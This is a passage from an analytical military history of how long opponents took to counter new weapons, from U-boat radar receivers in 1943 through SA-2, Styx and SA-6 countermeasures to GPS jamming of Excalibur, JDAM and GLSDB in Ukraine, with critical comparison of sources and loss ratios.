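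### Three wrong explanations

The navy had some evidence for each of its wrong explanations. The first was that Allied radar pulses now produced a sound too high to hear in the headphones. In March technicians added a visual indicator, the "Magic Eye", to Metox. By chance, some naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using inaudible pulses at the time, and the indicator detected them. These detections seem to have convinced the technicians for a couple of months that they had solved the problem.

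The second was infra-red detection. Crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, and the Germans had tried to develop their own infra-red detector. They spent much of the summer testing detectors and coating U-boats with special paint. When the British learned of this suspicion, they planted false evidence to support it. McCue adds that the paint made the U-boats easier to detect by radar.

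The third explanation was that aircraft were homing on radio waves from the Metox receiver itself. Metox did radiate strongly, and in German tests another receiver could detect it 30 miles away. A British prisoner then claimed that aircraft homed on Metox from very long ranges, but the Allies had considered this method and given it up as impractical. By mid-August, U-boat Command had banned the receiver, and each commander had to remove an essential part and lock it away.

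The Germans may also have tested the right explanation and wrongly rejected it. McCue writes that in May 1943 they introduced a receiver called Naxos-U, which could in principle detect a wavelength of 10 centimetres. It was too insensitive to pick up the Mark III, so they concluded that the Allies were not using such a radar. OP-20-G describes Naxos only as a response to the discovery in September. If McCue's date is right, someone had suspected 10-centimetre radar four months earlier.

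Sightings of U-boats fell from 81 in July to 7 in August because the U-boats had changed tactics. At the beginning of August, they went back to surfacing at night for as short a time as possible and began to keep close to the Spanish coast. The Metox replacement, known as Wanze or Hagenuk, seemed to work very well that month. *Horchtag* reports that on 8 September U-boat Command recorded that aircraft had sighted or attacked hardly any submarines since Wanze came into use. But Wanze covered wavelengths of 120 to 150 centimetres and could not detect the Mark III, and the first U-boat equipped with it did not sail until 8 August.

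### Naxos before and after its new aerial

Once U-boat Command knew the wavelength, a receiver followed quickly. U-boats had an improved Naxos by October 1943, but it was fragile and had a very short range. The crew had to mount its aerial each time the boat surfaced and take it down before diving. The commander of U-625 was lost at sea after trouble removing the aerial during a crash dive.

In early February 1944 a directional aerial called Fliege greatly increased the range of the Naxos receiver. OP-20-G considers Naxos effective from then on, while Sternhell and Thorndike date the first really effective receivers to April. The second German reply therefore took 11 to 14 months from the introduction of the Mark III. The Germans took six or seven of those months to recognize the new radar and most of the rest to build a receiver with adequate range.

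German industry was also slow. At a navy high command conference on 9 and 10 March, participants strongly blamed manufacturers, particularly Gema, for falling behind in radar (Oberkommando der Kriegsmarine, 1944).

The Germans responded much faster when they found the next British wavelength. A bomber carrying a 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin in January 1944, and the navy began work on a receiver without waiting for evidence that aircraft were using this wavelength at sea. The Mücke aerial was in operational use by May. The job was easier because the aerial worked with the existing Naxos receiver. But the response took four months, compared with about a year after Rotterdam, which suggests how much the misdiagnosis had delayed the earlier one.

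Sternhell and Thorndike tried to measure the effect of Naxos on night flying between October 1943 and January 1944, before the new aerial arrived. Based on results from earlier months, they expected 149 contacts. Aircrews made 46 sightings, and another 65 probable U-boats disappeared from the radar before anyone saw them. If Naxos caused the whole shortfall, it cut sightings by 69 per cent.

This is a maximum, as they acknowledge, and the true figure was probably much lower. U-boats were also surfacing less and taking a different route. Some of the contacts would have disappeared anyway, because aircrews had been reporting disappearing contacts since November 1942, when no U-boat had a 10-centimetre receiver.

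Allied aircrews nevertheless overestimated Naxos, and several squadrons switched off their radar. Sternhell and Thorndike judge that keeping the radar on could only have increased their contacts. Naxos was a weak countermeasure, but it had some of the effect of a strong one because aircrews believed in it. The British also developed Vixen, which gradually reduced the radar's power during an approach so that the U-boat's operator would not notice the aircraft closing. Vixen worked only if the radar made contact at 15 miles or more, which happened less than half the time, and it arrived too late for its effectiveness to be established.

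### McCue's estimate of how quickly changes wore off

McCue used the monthly sweep rates to estimate how the search responded to a typical innovation. He analysed the 24 months from February 1942 to January 1944. He left out January 1942 because its exceptionally high rate probably came from decrypted German messages.

He first had to account for the seasons, because the British tended to introduce equipment in spring and the Germans in autumn. Longer days could have made the British changes look more effective than they were, and shorter days could have done the same for the German ones. He mainly used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of 24 values into an average and twelve regular waves. He removed a strong wave that repeated every year and peaked in May. He acknowledges that this probably also removed some of the innovations' real effect, because they too followed a yearly pattern.

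As a check, he fitted a line relating the sweep rate to the length of the day:

sweep rate = 16 × hours of daylight − 42

This gives 214 for a 16-hour day and 86 for an 8-hour day. Daylight explained only 14 per cent of the variation. After either adjustment, the sweep rate still generally rose when the British introduced new equipment and fell when the Germans replied.

McCue then measured how closely each month's adjusted rate resembled those of later months. The correlations were positive and fairly large for gaps of one to four months, and small or negative for longer gaps. He concluded that an innovation changed the contest about every five months, but he was less confident in this conclusion because even the first four correlations narrowly failed the usual test of statistical significance.

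Finally, for each side, he estimated the average response that would link the dates of its innovations to the adjusted sweep rates. He gave each innovation a value of one, spread over several months if it came in gradually. The British innovations were the two radars. The German ones were Metox, Naxos, two orders to stay submerged as much as possible, and the periods when the Allies could not read the U-boats' Enigma cipher. He left out Wanze because it could not have worked.

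Each side's innovations helped it immediately, but the benefit disappeared between one and two months later. The sweep rate then moved against the innovator before swinging back and forth by smaller amounts. McCue estimates that this backlash began after about six to eight weeks. The benefit of maximum submergence, however, lasted much longer.

He suggests several causes for the backlash besides an enemy countermeasure. The other side might change its tactics, or crews might become overconfident in new equipment. People also tend to work harder for a while after any change. Crews might also stop following a tactic, as when Dönitz had to order maximum submergence a second time although he had never cancelled the first order.

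### Weaknesses in the estimate

The monthly figures show only that the backlash came between the first and second months, so they are too coarse to support an estimate of six to eight weeks.

There were also too few innovations for a reliable average. The British curve is based on only two radars, yet it covers 24 months and comes from 24 monthly values, and McCue gives no margin of error. He also calculated each side's response separately, although the changes overlapped. By his chronology, night radar patrols began in June 1942, and both the first order for maximum submergence and the first Metox sets followed in July. The backlash against the British radar and the immediate success of the German replies are therefore partly the same event.

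The 10-centimetre radar fits the average badly. After it entered service in February 1943, the sweep rate rose every month until May, from 94 to 210. By McCue's equation, longer days account for about 70 of that increase of 116, which leaves some improvement unexplained by daylight three months after the radar's introduction. The rate fell in June, which fits better when counting from April, when the introduction was complete. But the large fall did not come until August.

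Codebreaking could explain part of the rise in early 1943. The Allies could not read the U-boats' cipher for most of 1942, but could for most of 1943. McCue estimates that decrypts, when available, may have doubled the sweep rate by halving the area aircraft had to search. The rate less than doubled between January and March, from 61 to 104, so on that estimate decrypts alone could have produced the early increase. However, McCue based his figure on an analogy with German codebreaking against convoys, and according to the official British history of intelligence, decryption was usually too slow to direct an aircraft to a particular U-boat.

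A bad German decision, rather than the Mark III, probably explains part of the peak in May. In April Dönitz had ordered U-boats to submerge at night and cross on the surface by day, so that they could fight aircraft with their guns. Aircrews could see these U-boats without radar. Naval High Command's *Instructions regarding Defence against Enemy Aircraft when surfaced* told crews that if they spotted an aircraft too late, it was better to stay on the surface and fight than to dive.

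Submergence lowers the sweep rate even if the aircraft search just as well. *Offensive Search*, another chapter by Sternhell and Thorndike, compares crossings of a 300-mile band. A U-boat that spends 20 per cent of its time on the surface takes 71 hours to cross, including 14 on the surface. One that spends 10 per cent takes 125 hours, including 13 on the surface. Aircraft have almost the same chance of sighting either U-boat during its crossing. But the slower one stays in the Bay much longer and so adds more to the average number of U-boats present, which nearly halves the sweep rate.

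This matters most in late 1943, when average crossings took more than 100 hours. It cannot explain why sightings fell from about one per crossing in July to one per six crossings in August, because the crossing time hardly changed. Sightings fell mainly because U-boats had stopped surfacing by day and moved to the Spanish coast.

McCue also argues that the British kept a lasting advantage, since the seasonally adjusted rate almost always stayed above 125, its level before night radar patrols began. This claim depends heavily on the seasonal adjustment. The unadjusted rate was below 125 in 13 of the 20 months from June 1942 to January 1944. It had been above 170 in every month from February to May 1942, although aircrews made only 33 sightings in that time.

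The backlash also differs from effective exploitation, because it marks when an innovation's net benefit disappeared for any reason, including tactics that required no knowledge of the radar's wavelength. The dates of the receivers are a better guide to how long the Germans took to learn and counter the radar itself, which was about four months for Metox and 11 to 14 months for Naxos. Even the Naxos figure is only the time until a receiver worked well, not until sightings fell, because McCue's monthly series ends before the Fliege aerial arrived. U-boats began to use snorkels at about the same time, which let them run their diesel engines while almost completely submerged, so any later fall in sightings would have had two causes.

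These longer times agree with McCue's broader judgement that both sides in the campaign adopted new equipment so slowly that even a device with an obvious counter could be useful for a while. The enemy had to notice the device, argue about what it was, and then build a counter.

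## Firing and loss records of guided missiles, 1965 to 1982

The record is better for guided missiles than for acoustic torpedoes because witnesses often counted the shots as well as the hits. Over North Vietnam, American jamming more than halved the effectiveness of the Soviet SA-2 missile about two years after it first shot down an American aircraft there. Israel defeated the Styx anti-ship missile six years after the missile's first success, and destroyed Syria's SA-6 batteries almost nine years after that missile's first heavy use. Both of these intervals were mostly peacetime, so they are only upper limits on how long the counters took.

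### How the SA-2 followed its target

The SA-2 was an anti-aircraft missile without a seeker. Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official US Air Force history, explains that a ground radar called Fan Song tracked both the target and the missile. One of its antennas scanned from side to side and the other up and down. A beacon on the missile replied to the radar to mark the missile's position. A computer calculated where the missile should meet the target, and a separate transmitter sent steering commands to the missile. Another command armed the warhead near that point, and a small radar in the missile, called a proximity fuze, detonated it close to the aircraft.

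An opponent could therefore try to jam the tracking beam, the beacon, the commands or the fuze. The signals also gave pilots some warning. Fan Song operators doubled the radar's pulse rate 30 to 40 seconds before firing, and the guidance signal began within four seconds after launch. A pilot whose search receiver picked up these changes could make a diving or climbing turn that the missile could not follow. The missile was ineffective below 3,000 feet.

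On 24 July 1965, an SA-2 destroyed one of four American F-4C fighters west of Hanoi and damaged the other three. American reconnaissance aircraft had detected a Fan Song signal the day before this first loss and again shortly before the launch.

The SA-2 was already well known by July 1965. HistoryNet dates the first SA-2 regiment to December 1957 and the missile's first success to 7 October 1959, when a Chinese battery shot down a Taiwanese reconnaissance aircraft. SA-2s later shot down American U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union and Cuba. By the end of 1963, the US Air Force was testing a jammer designed for the Fan Song radar. July 1965 is the best starting date for the contest over North Vietnam, but measuring the lag from the missile's first combat use anywhere would add almost six years.

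### Low flying and the first jammers

American pilots first tried to avoid the missile by flying under it. Three days after the first loss, F-105 fighter-bombers attacked two missile sites at between 50 and 100 feet. The Air Force lost six aircraft, four to gunfire and two in a collision after gunfire had damaged one of them. One of the sites may have been a decoy. Light anti-aircraft guns and machine guns caused 90 per cent of American losses over the North between March and December 1965. Some of these losses were an indirect result of the missile, because it had driven aircraft down into the guns' range, but a count of missile hits does not include them.

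The first counter based on the radar's logic came on 16 September, 54 days after the first loss, when a US Navy pilot reported jamming a Fan Song that was tracking him. His ALQ-51 jammer responded to the radar's pulses with signals that gave a false position. Four days later, a group of Navy A-6 bombers used the same equipment while escaping six missiles. The Navy could hardly have designed, built and fitted such a device in 54 days, so most of the work must have been done earlier.

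The Air Force also had a jammer, an underwing pod called the QRC-160-1, but could not make it work in combat. When it tried the pod on reconnaissance aircraft in the spring of 1965, the internal parts could not withstand the stress of high-speed flight, and the pod's shape twisted the aircraft's wing tips. The Air Force withdrew it and had no satisfactory replacement in combat until autumn 1966. Much of this delay came from mechanical problems rather than ignorance of the radar.

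### What the drones recorded

The beacon and fuze were harder to study than the ground radar because they transmitted weakly and only briefly. In *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned*, an article from the CIA's professional journal, Soohoo calls them the prime intelligence targets for anyone designing countermeasures. If engineers knew how the fuze worked, they could make the warhead explode at a harmless distance. Jamming the beacon would make the ground computer lose track of the missile and steer it wrongly.

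The Air Force sent drones for the missiles to shoot at so that it could record these signals. Each drone carried equipment to collect the signals before the missile destroyed it, and a device that strengthened its radar echo. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* reports that flights on 20 October and 6 November 1965 captured some signals, but not those from the fuze. Weapons and Warfare says instead that overheating made the equipment fail on all three drones' first missions.

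Both accounts describe another flight on 13 February 1966, after repairs. Weapons and Warfare says the drone detected the missile's command signal before being destroyed. Histories usually credit this flight with recording the fuze signal too. Weapons and Warfare identifies the radar as a Fan Song E, which is probably wrong, because Soohoo places that version only in the Soviet Union and a few allied countries.

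The flight took place 204 days after the first American loss, and Weapons and Warfare calls it arguably a pivotal moment in the war. It was probably not essential to the first successful Air Force pods, because tests in Florida had already indicated by the end of January, two weeks before the flight, that an improved pod worked against Fan Song. That pod jammed the radar's tracking beam, which aircraft could record from a distance. The drone's data would have been more useful for jamming the beacon, which the Air Force began to do in combat 22 months after the flight. Nalty cannot settle how much the recordings helped, because he wrote his history without access to the most secret intelligence.

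### Why the pods needed a formation

The improved pod was about seven and a half feet long, weighed 200 pounds and held four noise transmitters. Ground crews set its frequencies before take-off, and the pilot only had to switch it on and off.

Jamming noise hides an aircraft's range from a radar but not its direction, because the noise comes from the aircraft. Several aircraft spaced apart could also blur the direction, because the radar received noise from all of them at once. Flying too close together made them a single compact target, and banking steeply pointed the strongest part of the jamming away from the radar. Even in level flight, an aircraft with two jamming pods was protected only until it came within 8 to 10 nautical miles of the site, where its echo became strong enough to show through the noise.

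By 1968 the two main F-105 wings flew slightly different four-aircraft formations. One was 3,000 to 4,000 feet across and 750 feet from top to bottom, and the other was 3,500 feet across and 1,500 feet deep. Both made it harder to aim bombs in a dive, so pilots left the formation about a minute before attacking.

The Air Force tested the pods over North Vietnam between 26 September and 8 October 1966, in 19 missions of four aircraft each. On the last day, three groups attacked an oil depot near Hanoi. In the first group, the two aircraft without working pods met intense gunfire, and a missile narrowly missed one of them. The two with working pods met only light to moderate fire. The third group, flying at 12,000 to 16,000 feet with all its pods working, saw no missiles or shell bursts. The groups flew at different heights and arrived at different times, so this was not a controlled comparison.

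The Air Force began to fit pods widely in January 1967, about 18 months after the first loss. The pods let pilots approach at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, above most light guns, so the pods probably reduced losses to guns as well as missiles.

### How the missile crews adapted

North Vietnamese crews responded largely by changing how they used their equipment. Some aimed at the centre of the noise and found its range by comparing its direction from two widely separated radars. Others tracked the approaching aircraft with different radars and switched on Fan Song only when the aircraft came within range. They started it at the higher pulse rate, so American pilots no longer heard the rate double before a launch.

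In November 1967, about ten months after jamming pods came into wide use, SA-2s shot down eight American aircraft in four days despite the pods. Investigators found that some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band the pods covered. American pilots had also bunched together to drop their bombs in a tighter pattern, which made them easier to track. The Air Force immediately ordered them to spread out and retuned the pods.

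In December 1967, the Air Force began to jam the SA-2 missile's beacon. The jamming worked even when a missile crew tracked the aircraft by eye, which a new optical sight made possible in 1968. From December until 1 April 1968, crews fired about 495 SA-2s at F-105s that were hunting radar sites. They shot down three F-105s, two of which had been jamming the tracking beam instead of the beacon.

That is 165 missiles for each aircraft lost, but jamming was only one reason for the result. The F-105s carried missiles that homed on radar signals, so Fan Song crews risked attack whenever they transmitted. Between April and June 1968, American aircraft fired 35 of these missiles in southern North Vietnam without causing visible damage. Even so, the radar crews began transmitting only briefly and at irregular intervals, which made it harder for them to track a target through jamming.

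The North Vietnamese may have had no technical answer to beacon jamming until December 1972, when they seemed to be using missiles with a stronger beacon. If so, the United States could exploit the original beacon for five years, but it did little bombing of the North for more than three of them. American fighter-bomber crews still considered beacon jamming their most effective electronic countermeasure in 1972.

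### Missiles fired for each aircraft lost

Nalty gives several counts of missiles and losses, each covering a different group of aircraft.

| Period | Aircraft counted | Missiles | Losses | Missiles per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to October 1966 | Without pods | 548 | 15 | 37 |
| April to October 1967 | With pods | Not given | Not given | About 83 |
| August to December 1967 | Air Force | 983 | 17 | 58 |
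| April to August 1972 | Air Force | 1,325 | 13 | 102 |
| April to October 1972 | With pods | 2,661 | 41 | 65 |
| 18 to 29 December 1972 | B-52 bombers | 882 | 15 | 59 |

The best evidence that the pods worked is that shooting down an aircraft took more than twice as many missiles in 1967 as in the same months of 1966. By this measure, effective exploitation began between January and October 1967, 18 to 27 months after the first loss. However, weather, targets, and the skill of pilots and missile crews had also changed.

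The other figures vary with the period and aircraft counted, so someone could easily choose a ratio to support a claim. Air Force headquarters in Vietnam compared 58 missiles per loss in late 1967 with 102 in 1972, and credited the improvement to chaff, which it called the only major change. The earlier period included the eight losses in November, and the Air Force's electronic warfare centre warned against such simple comparisons. Extending the 1972 period by two months and counting a different group of aircraft lowers the figure from 102 to 65.

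*Crow Ressurection* (Howard, 2013), a US Air Force thesis, reports that Air Force losses in a heavily defended area fell from 50 to 16 per cent, apparently as a share of its total losses, after it introduced pods. The figure for the Navy there, which did not use pods, was 50 per cent. This makes it less likely that Air Force losses fell because the defences had weakened generally. But some Navy aircraft had built-in jammers, so the comparison is between two kinds of protection.

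The number of missiles is uncertain too, because the American figures are mostly sightings, and several pilots could report the same missile. *"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012), an unsigned web history, gives between 5,366 and 6,037 sightings up to 1 April 1968. Adding Nalty's figures for 1972 brings the total to at least 8,900. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War* puts North Vietnamese launches at 5,800 for the whole war. If the lower figure is right, the American ratios may be about 50 per cent too high.

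North Vietnamese claims about losses are much less believable. North Vietnam claimed that the SA-2 shot down 1,046 American aircraft, or one for about every six missiles fired. The United States confirmed 205 losses to surface-to-air missiles of all types, which implies at least 28 SA-2s fired per loss. HistoryNet also reports that 45 per cent of SA-2 launches failed. A ratio that counts these failures as misses overstates the effect of jamming, because it includes faults in the missile.

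Miss distances are more informative than losses because hits were rare and every missile provides a measurement. A study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff found that, of the missiles that missed in 1972, 22.5 per cent passed within 200 feet of the aircraft outside the chaff corridors, compared with 6.5 per cent inside them. Airmen had to judge many of these distances by eye, but the difference is large.

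### The B-52 turn over Hanoi

In December 1972, the missile crews exploited a predictable pattern in the American attacks. B-52s usually arrived at about 35,000 feet and turned sharply after dropping their bombs. The turn pointed their jammers away from the radar below. A crew could follow the jamming noise without transmitting, estimate the range from the bombers' usual height, and then switch on its Fan Song radar for a couple of seconds during the turn.

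The bombers made these turns on the first three nights because American planners wanted them out of missile range as quickly as possible. Three were lost on 18 December, none on the 19th and six on the 20th. For the next night, planners told 24 of the 30 bombers to fly straight on towards the sea. An analysis that arrived on the 23rd confirmed that missiles had hit all three bombers lost on the first night while they were turning. None of their groups had been jamming the missile beacon.

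Nalty reports that the defenders fired 567 missiles and shot down nine bombers in the first three nights, or one for every 63 missiles. Over the remaining eight nights they fired 315 and shot down six, or one for every 53. These figures do not support his claim that the missiles' effectiveness declined rapidly after the third night. Nightly bomber losses fell because the defenders were firing fewer missiles, which Nalty says were running out. With so few losses, the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the new tactics made each missile less effective. Howard puts the total fired at 1,285 instead of 882, which would raise the overall ratio from 59 missiles per bomber to 86.

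### Styx and the largest echo

The Styx is a radar-guided missile that small boats can fire at ships. It had been in Soviet service for about seven years when Egyptian boats fired four at the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said on 21 October 1967. Three hit, the ship sank, and 47 men died.

An autopilot steered the missile towards the target area. At a set distance, its radar seeker switched on, searched the sea ahead and locked on to the strongest echo. The seeker could not reliably distinguish a ship from a cloud of chaff, so an opponent could divert the missile by producing a stronger echo than the ship's.

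Israel's missile boats used this rule in October 1973. They fired chaff rockets to create false ships on enemy radar, which tempted Syrian and Egyptian crews to fire too early or at nothing. They used jamming and more chaff to divert missiles already in flight. Israel's Gabriel missile had about half the range of the Styx, so the boats had to survive the enemy's first shots before they could fire back.

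Israeli missile boats sank five Syrian vessels off Latakia on the first night of the 1973 war and three Egyptian missile boats off Baltim two nights later. The usual estimate is that Syria and Egypt fired about 50 Styx missiles during the war without hitting an Israeli missile boat, whereas three of the four fired at the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967 had hit. If each shot in 1973 had the same independent chance of hitting, 50 straight misses would be unlikely with a chance above about 6 per cent.

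Chaff and jamming probably caused much of this difference, but the targets had changed too. The Eilat was a Second World War destroyer with no effective defence against the missile. The boats of 1973 were smaller and faster, and their weaker radar echoes were easier to cover with chaff. Crews also fired some of the missiles at long range or at false targets, so the seekers may never have detected a real ship.

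The Styx was still deadly to an unprepared opponent in December 1971, when Indian boats used it to sink a Pakistani destroyer and a minesweeper off Karachi. Any date for its defeat therefore applies to only one opponent. Israel defeated the missile in October 1973, just under six years after losing the Eilat, but most accounts agree that the Israeli navy had begun work on electronic defences before that loss. The defences could have been ready well before October 1973, but there was no earlier large missile battle in which to use them.

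### SA-6 in 1973 and 1982

The SA-6 is a mobile anti-aircraft missile that homes on the reflection of a continuous radar beam, which a ground radar points at the aircraft. The jamming pods Israel used in October 1973 had been designed mainly for older missiles and did not protect its aircraft against this beam. Pilots who flew low to escape it met heavy gunfire, as American pilots had in Vietnam.

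Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the 19 days of the 1973 war. No agreed figure exists for how many the SA-6 shot down or how many missiles the Arab crews fired, so a ratio like those for the SA-2 would be misleading. In one attack on Syrian missile batteries on 7 October, Israel lost six Phantom fighters and destroyed only one battery. Many of the batteries had moved since Israel last photographed them, so the failure had as much to do with finding the missiles as with jamming them.

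On 9 June 1982, Israel attacked 19 Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, most of them equipped with the SA-6. The usual count is 17 batteries destroyed that day and no Israeli aircraft lost to the missiles, though some accounts give fewer batteries. The SA-6 had first inflicted heavy losses on Israel eight years and eight months earlier.

Israel's knowledge of the SA-6 helped, since by 1982 it had jammers and radar-homing weapons suited to the missile's signals. But much of the attack would have worked against a different missile. Reconnaissance drones had already photographed the batteries and located their radars. When the attack began, other drones imitated attacking aircraft, and Syrian crews switched on their radars and fired at them. This revealed the radars' positions and used up missiles before the main strike arrived. The decoys exploited the crews' readiness to fire and did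 not need to deceive the missile's seeker.

Israel had also planned the attack in detail, with artillery, radar-homing missiles, jamming and bombing in a timed sequence. Syria made this easier by leaving many of its batteries in the same places for long periods after moving them into the valley in the spring of 1981, although mobility had helped protect the SA-6 in 1973.

Israel used all of these together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The older SA-2 and SA-3 batteries in the valley were vulnerable to the same attack, which suggests that a flaw particular to the SA-6 was not decisive. The 1982 attack is therefore good evidence that Israel could destroy a fixed deployment of SA-6s, but much weaker evidence of how long Israel took to learn and exploit the missile's logic.

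### A lag with years of peace inside it

During continuous fighting, a military can tell from the next month's losses whether a counter has begun to work, but after the war ends it may have no such evidence for years.

| Missile | First losses to the opponent in this contest | Clear evidence that the opponent could defeat it | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-2 | July 1965 | January to October 1967 | 18 to 27 months |
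| Styx | October 1967 | October 1973 | Just under 6 years |
| SA-6 | October 1973 | June 1982 | 8 years 8 months |

The record shows only that the counters to the Styx and SA-6 were ready by the next battle, so the times for these missiles are maximums, unlike the lag in a censored case, which is a minimum. Treating six years as the time Israel needed to defeat the Styx could make the missile look much more durable than it was.

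Counting only days of combat would not solve the problem, because engineers can also work in peacetime. By that measure, Israel defeated the Styx almost at once in 1973, even though it had spent years building boats and jammers.

Peace can also weaken a working countermeasure. American aircraft carried jamming pods less often after the bombing of North Vietnam stopped in 1968. Robert Belli, a pilot who hunted radar sites, had no pod when an SA-2 missile shot him down in December 1971. He blamed the light threat and rapid personnel turnover for the loss of earlier experience. *Electronic Combat Support for an Expeditionary Air Force* (Rentfrow, 2001) describes a similar decline after the Cold War, when the US Air Force relied on stealth and neglected aircraft that could suppress enemy defences.

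While an enemy learns to defeat a missile, the missile's owner has the same years to change it. The Soviet Union had almost six years after the sinking of the Eilat to replace the simple seekers on its allies' missiles, but Syria and Egypt still went to war in 1973 with missiles that chaff could draw away.

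## Hit rates and field reports from Ukraine

The fighting in Ukraine has had no long pause since Russia invaded in February 2022, unlike the contests over the Styx and the SA-6. Two American satellite-guided weapons lost much of their accuracy there in 2023, and a third failed when Ukraine first tried it. Russia also changed its drones and ballistic missiles, but the effect of those changes is hard to separate from that of Ukraine's shortage of interceptors. The shortest adaptation times quoted from this war have the weakest evidence.

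### Four accounts of Excalibur

Excalibur is a 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates entered before firing. It tracks its movement with inertial sensors and corrects its estimated position with GPS signals, which Russian forces jam.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reported the fastest decline. His testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), put the shell's success rate at 70 per cent when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later. A footnote attributes this and his other Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling, a land warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, but cites no document.

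Two months later, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments that showed a slower fall, from more than half the shells hitting their targets early in 2023 to less than 10 per cent after several months. The New York Times saw one of the same reports, but sources only described a second to its reporter, according to the version of its article in The Japan Times. Kyiv Post relays the New York Times's figures, which cover nearly 3,000 shells fired on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. The Economist's *Electronic warfare* (2023) dates the change to March 2023, when weeks went by without a hit.

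| Account | Early result | Later result | Time between | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% | 6% | 6 weeks from first use | Credited to Watling |
| The Washington Post | Over 50% | Below 10% | Several months in 2023 | Ukrainian assessment of observed shells |
| Kyiv Post, from the New York Times | 55% in January 2023 | 6% in August 2023 | 7 months | Same Ukrainian reports |
| *Electronic warfare* | Success early in the war | Weeks without a hit from March 2023 | Not given | No counts |

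Patt's six weeks are hard to reconcile with the other accounts if they are counted from the shell's first use. The Ukrainian sample begins in December 2022, and the Economist reports that gunners used the shell successfully early in the war. Six weeks after first use was therefore mid-February 2023 at the latest, and probably well before that. But the Ukrainian hit rate for January was still 55 per cent. Six weeks is more likely how long the hit rate took to collapse once it began to fall, perhaps in one unit or sector.

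Averaging over several fronts can make a sudden fall in the hit rate look gradual. Suppose three fronts fire equal numbers of shells, and on each the hit rate drops from 60 to 6 per cent in six weeks. If the drop begins on the second front two months after the first, and on the third two months after that, the combined rate takes five and a half months to reach 6 per cent, though gunners on any one front would remember a drop over six weeks. Units in Ukraine did stop using the shell at different times. An artillery commander in the Donetsk region said that his unit had stopped in early 2023, while others were still firing it in August.

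The August figure is also uncertain because, according to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see many of them land. If observers saw 50 shells that month and three hit, the rate would be 6 per cent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1 to 17 per cent. Even 17 per cent would be a large fall from 55. Falling use could also bias the figure upward if the units with the worst results stopped first, or downward if gunners saved their last shells for harder targets.

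The reported costs do not quite match the hit rates. The cost of a successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million when, at worst, one shell in 19 hit. That works out to $100,000 per shell, so $300,000 would buy three shells per hit, a hit rate of 33 per cent rather than the reported 55 per cent. Either the January cost included something besides shells, or the initial hit rate was lower than reported.

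Jamming was probably the main cause but may not have been the only one. Guided 155 mm shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Kyiv Post points out that wrong target coordinates, especially for height, could also cause misses, and that the reports do not define a hit.

Excalibur's results had therefore collapsed on at least some fronts by about March 2023, and generally by August. The exploitation lag was at least three months, and probably longer, counting from the start of the Ukrainian sample. Russia had also invested in electronic warfare for years before the invasion, so it already had capabilities to build on when Ukraine first fired Excalibur.

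There is no sign of a recovery by May 2024. The United States had stopped supplying the Excalibur shell about six months earlier, and Ukrainian gunners had largely abandoned it before that, partly because it needed time-consuming calculations and programming. However, *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a RUSI study (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), lists Excalibur among the shells that Ukraine was using against Russian guns at the end of 2023. Some units may have kept using it, or the study may be listing what Ukraine owned, whether or not it still worked.

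### JDAM and the small-diameter bomb

JDAM is a kit that uses inertial sensors and GPS to guide an ordinary aircraft bomb. According to Ukrainian assessments reported in The Washington Post, it surprised the Russians when it was introduced in February 2023, but its success rate dropped within weeks. Bombs missed by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile.

Ukraine reported the problem, and improved guidance systems arrived in May. The update came after about three months, so Russia had at most that long to exploit the original version. Russian forces then increased their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, about two months after the update. Even so, the overall rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year, and Ukraine was still using the bomb in May 2024. Without monthly figures, it is impossible to say how low the July rate was or how fully it recovered.

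The largest misses suggest that something besides the loss of the GPS signal contributed. The US Air Force expects half of all JDAMs to land within 5 metres of the target with GPS, and within 30 metres without it on flights of up to 100 seconds. The 30-metre figure depends on the aircraft giving the bomb accurate starting data. Kyiv Post doubts whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed fighters could pass on all the data that a Western aircraft would.

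The GBU-39 small-diameter bomb did much better. Nearly 90 per cent of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets. Ukraine first received the bomb in November 2023, and the assessments date from no later than April 2024, so they cover at most about five months of use.

The ground-launched version, GLSDB, puts the same bomb on a rocket, and Ukraine found it ineffective. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in April 2024 that a weapon adapted for ground launch had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics. He did not name the weapon, but experts identified it as the GLSDB. He said that troops fighting for their lives try a new weapon three times and then throw it aside. In May 2024, the Americans were still adjusting the GLSDB before supplying it again.

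GLSDB has no exploitation lag in the sense used here, because it had no period of success for Russia to end. The air-dropped GBU-39 performed well, so it is unlikely that the Russians had simply learned to defeat the bomb's guidance. Launching it from the ground must have mattered somehow, though the two versions may also have flown against different defences.

Accounts of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, conflict. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that it had become completely ineffective in the second year of the war. The same article reports that Kyiv still considered its rockets effective, although jamming could make them miss by 50 feet or more. A rocket that misses by that much leaves a pontoon bridge intact but may still destroy an ammunition depot, so both judgements could be honest. The Ukrainian documents did not assess the guided rockets,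 so there is no hit rate to settle the disagreement.

### Two weeks for a weapon, three months for a radio

Patt's testimony also includes two rules of thumb that others have repeated: a new weapon is at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerge, and a radio lasts about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace it. Both apparently come from Watling, like the Excalibur figure. Patt does not say how many weapons or radios the rules cover, in which years, or how anyone measured efficiency. Watling may have good field notes to support the rules, but nobody can check them from what Patt published.

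Repetition has made these figures look better supported than they are, since they all come from one source. The New York Times quoted both rules from Patt, and Kyiv Post then quoted the New York Times. By then, Watling's name had disappeared.

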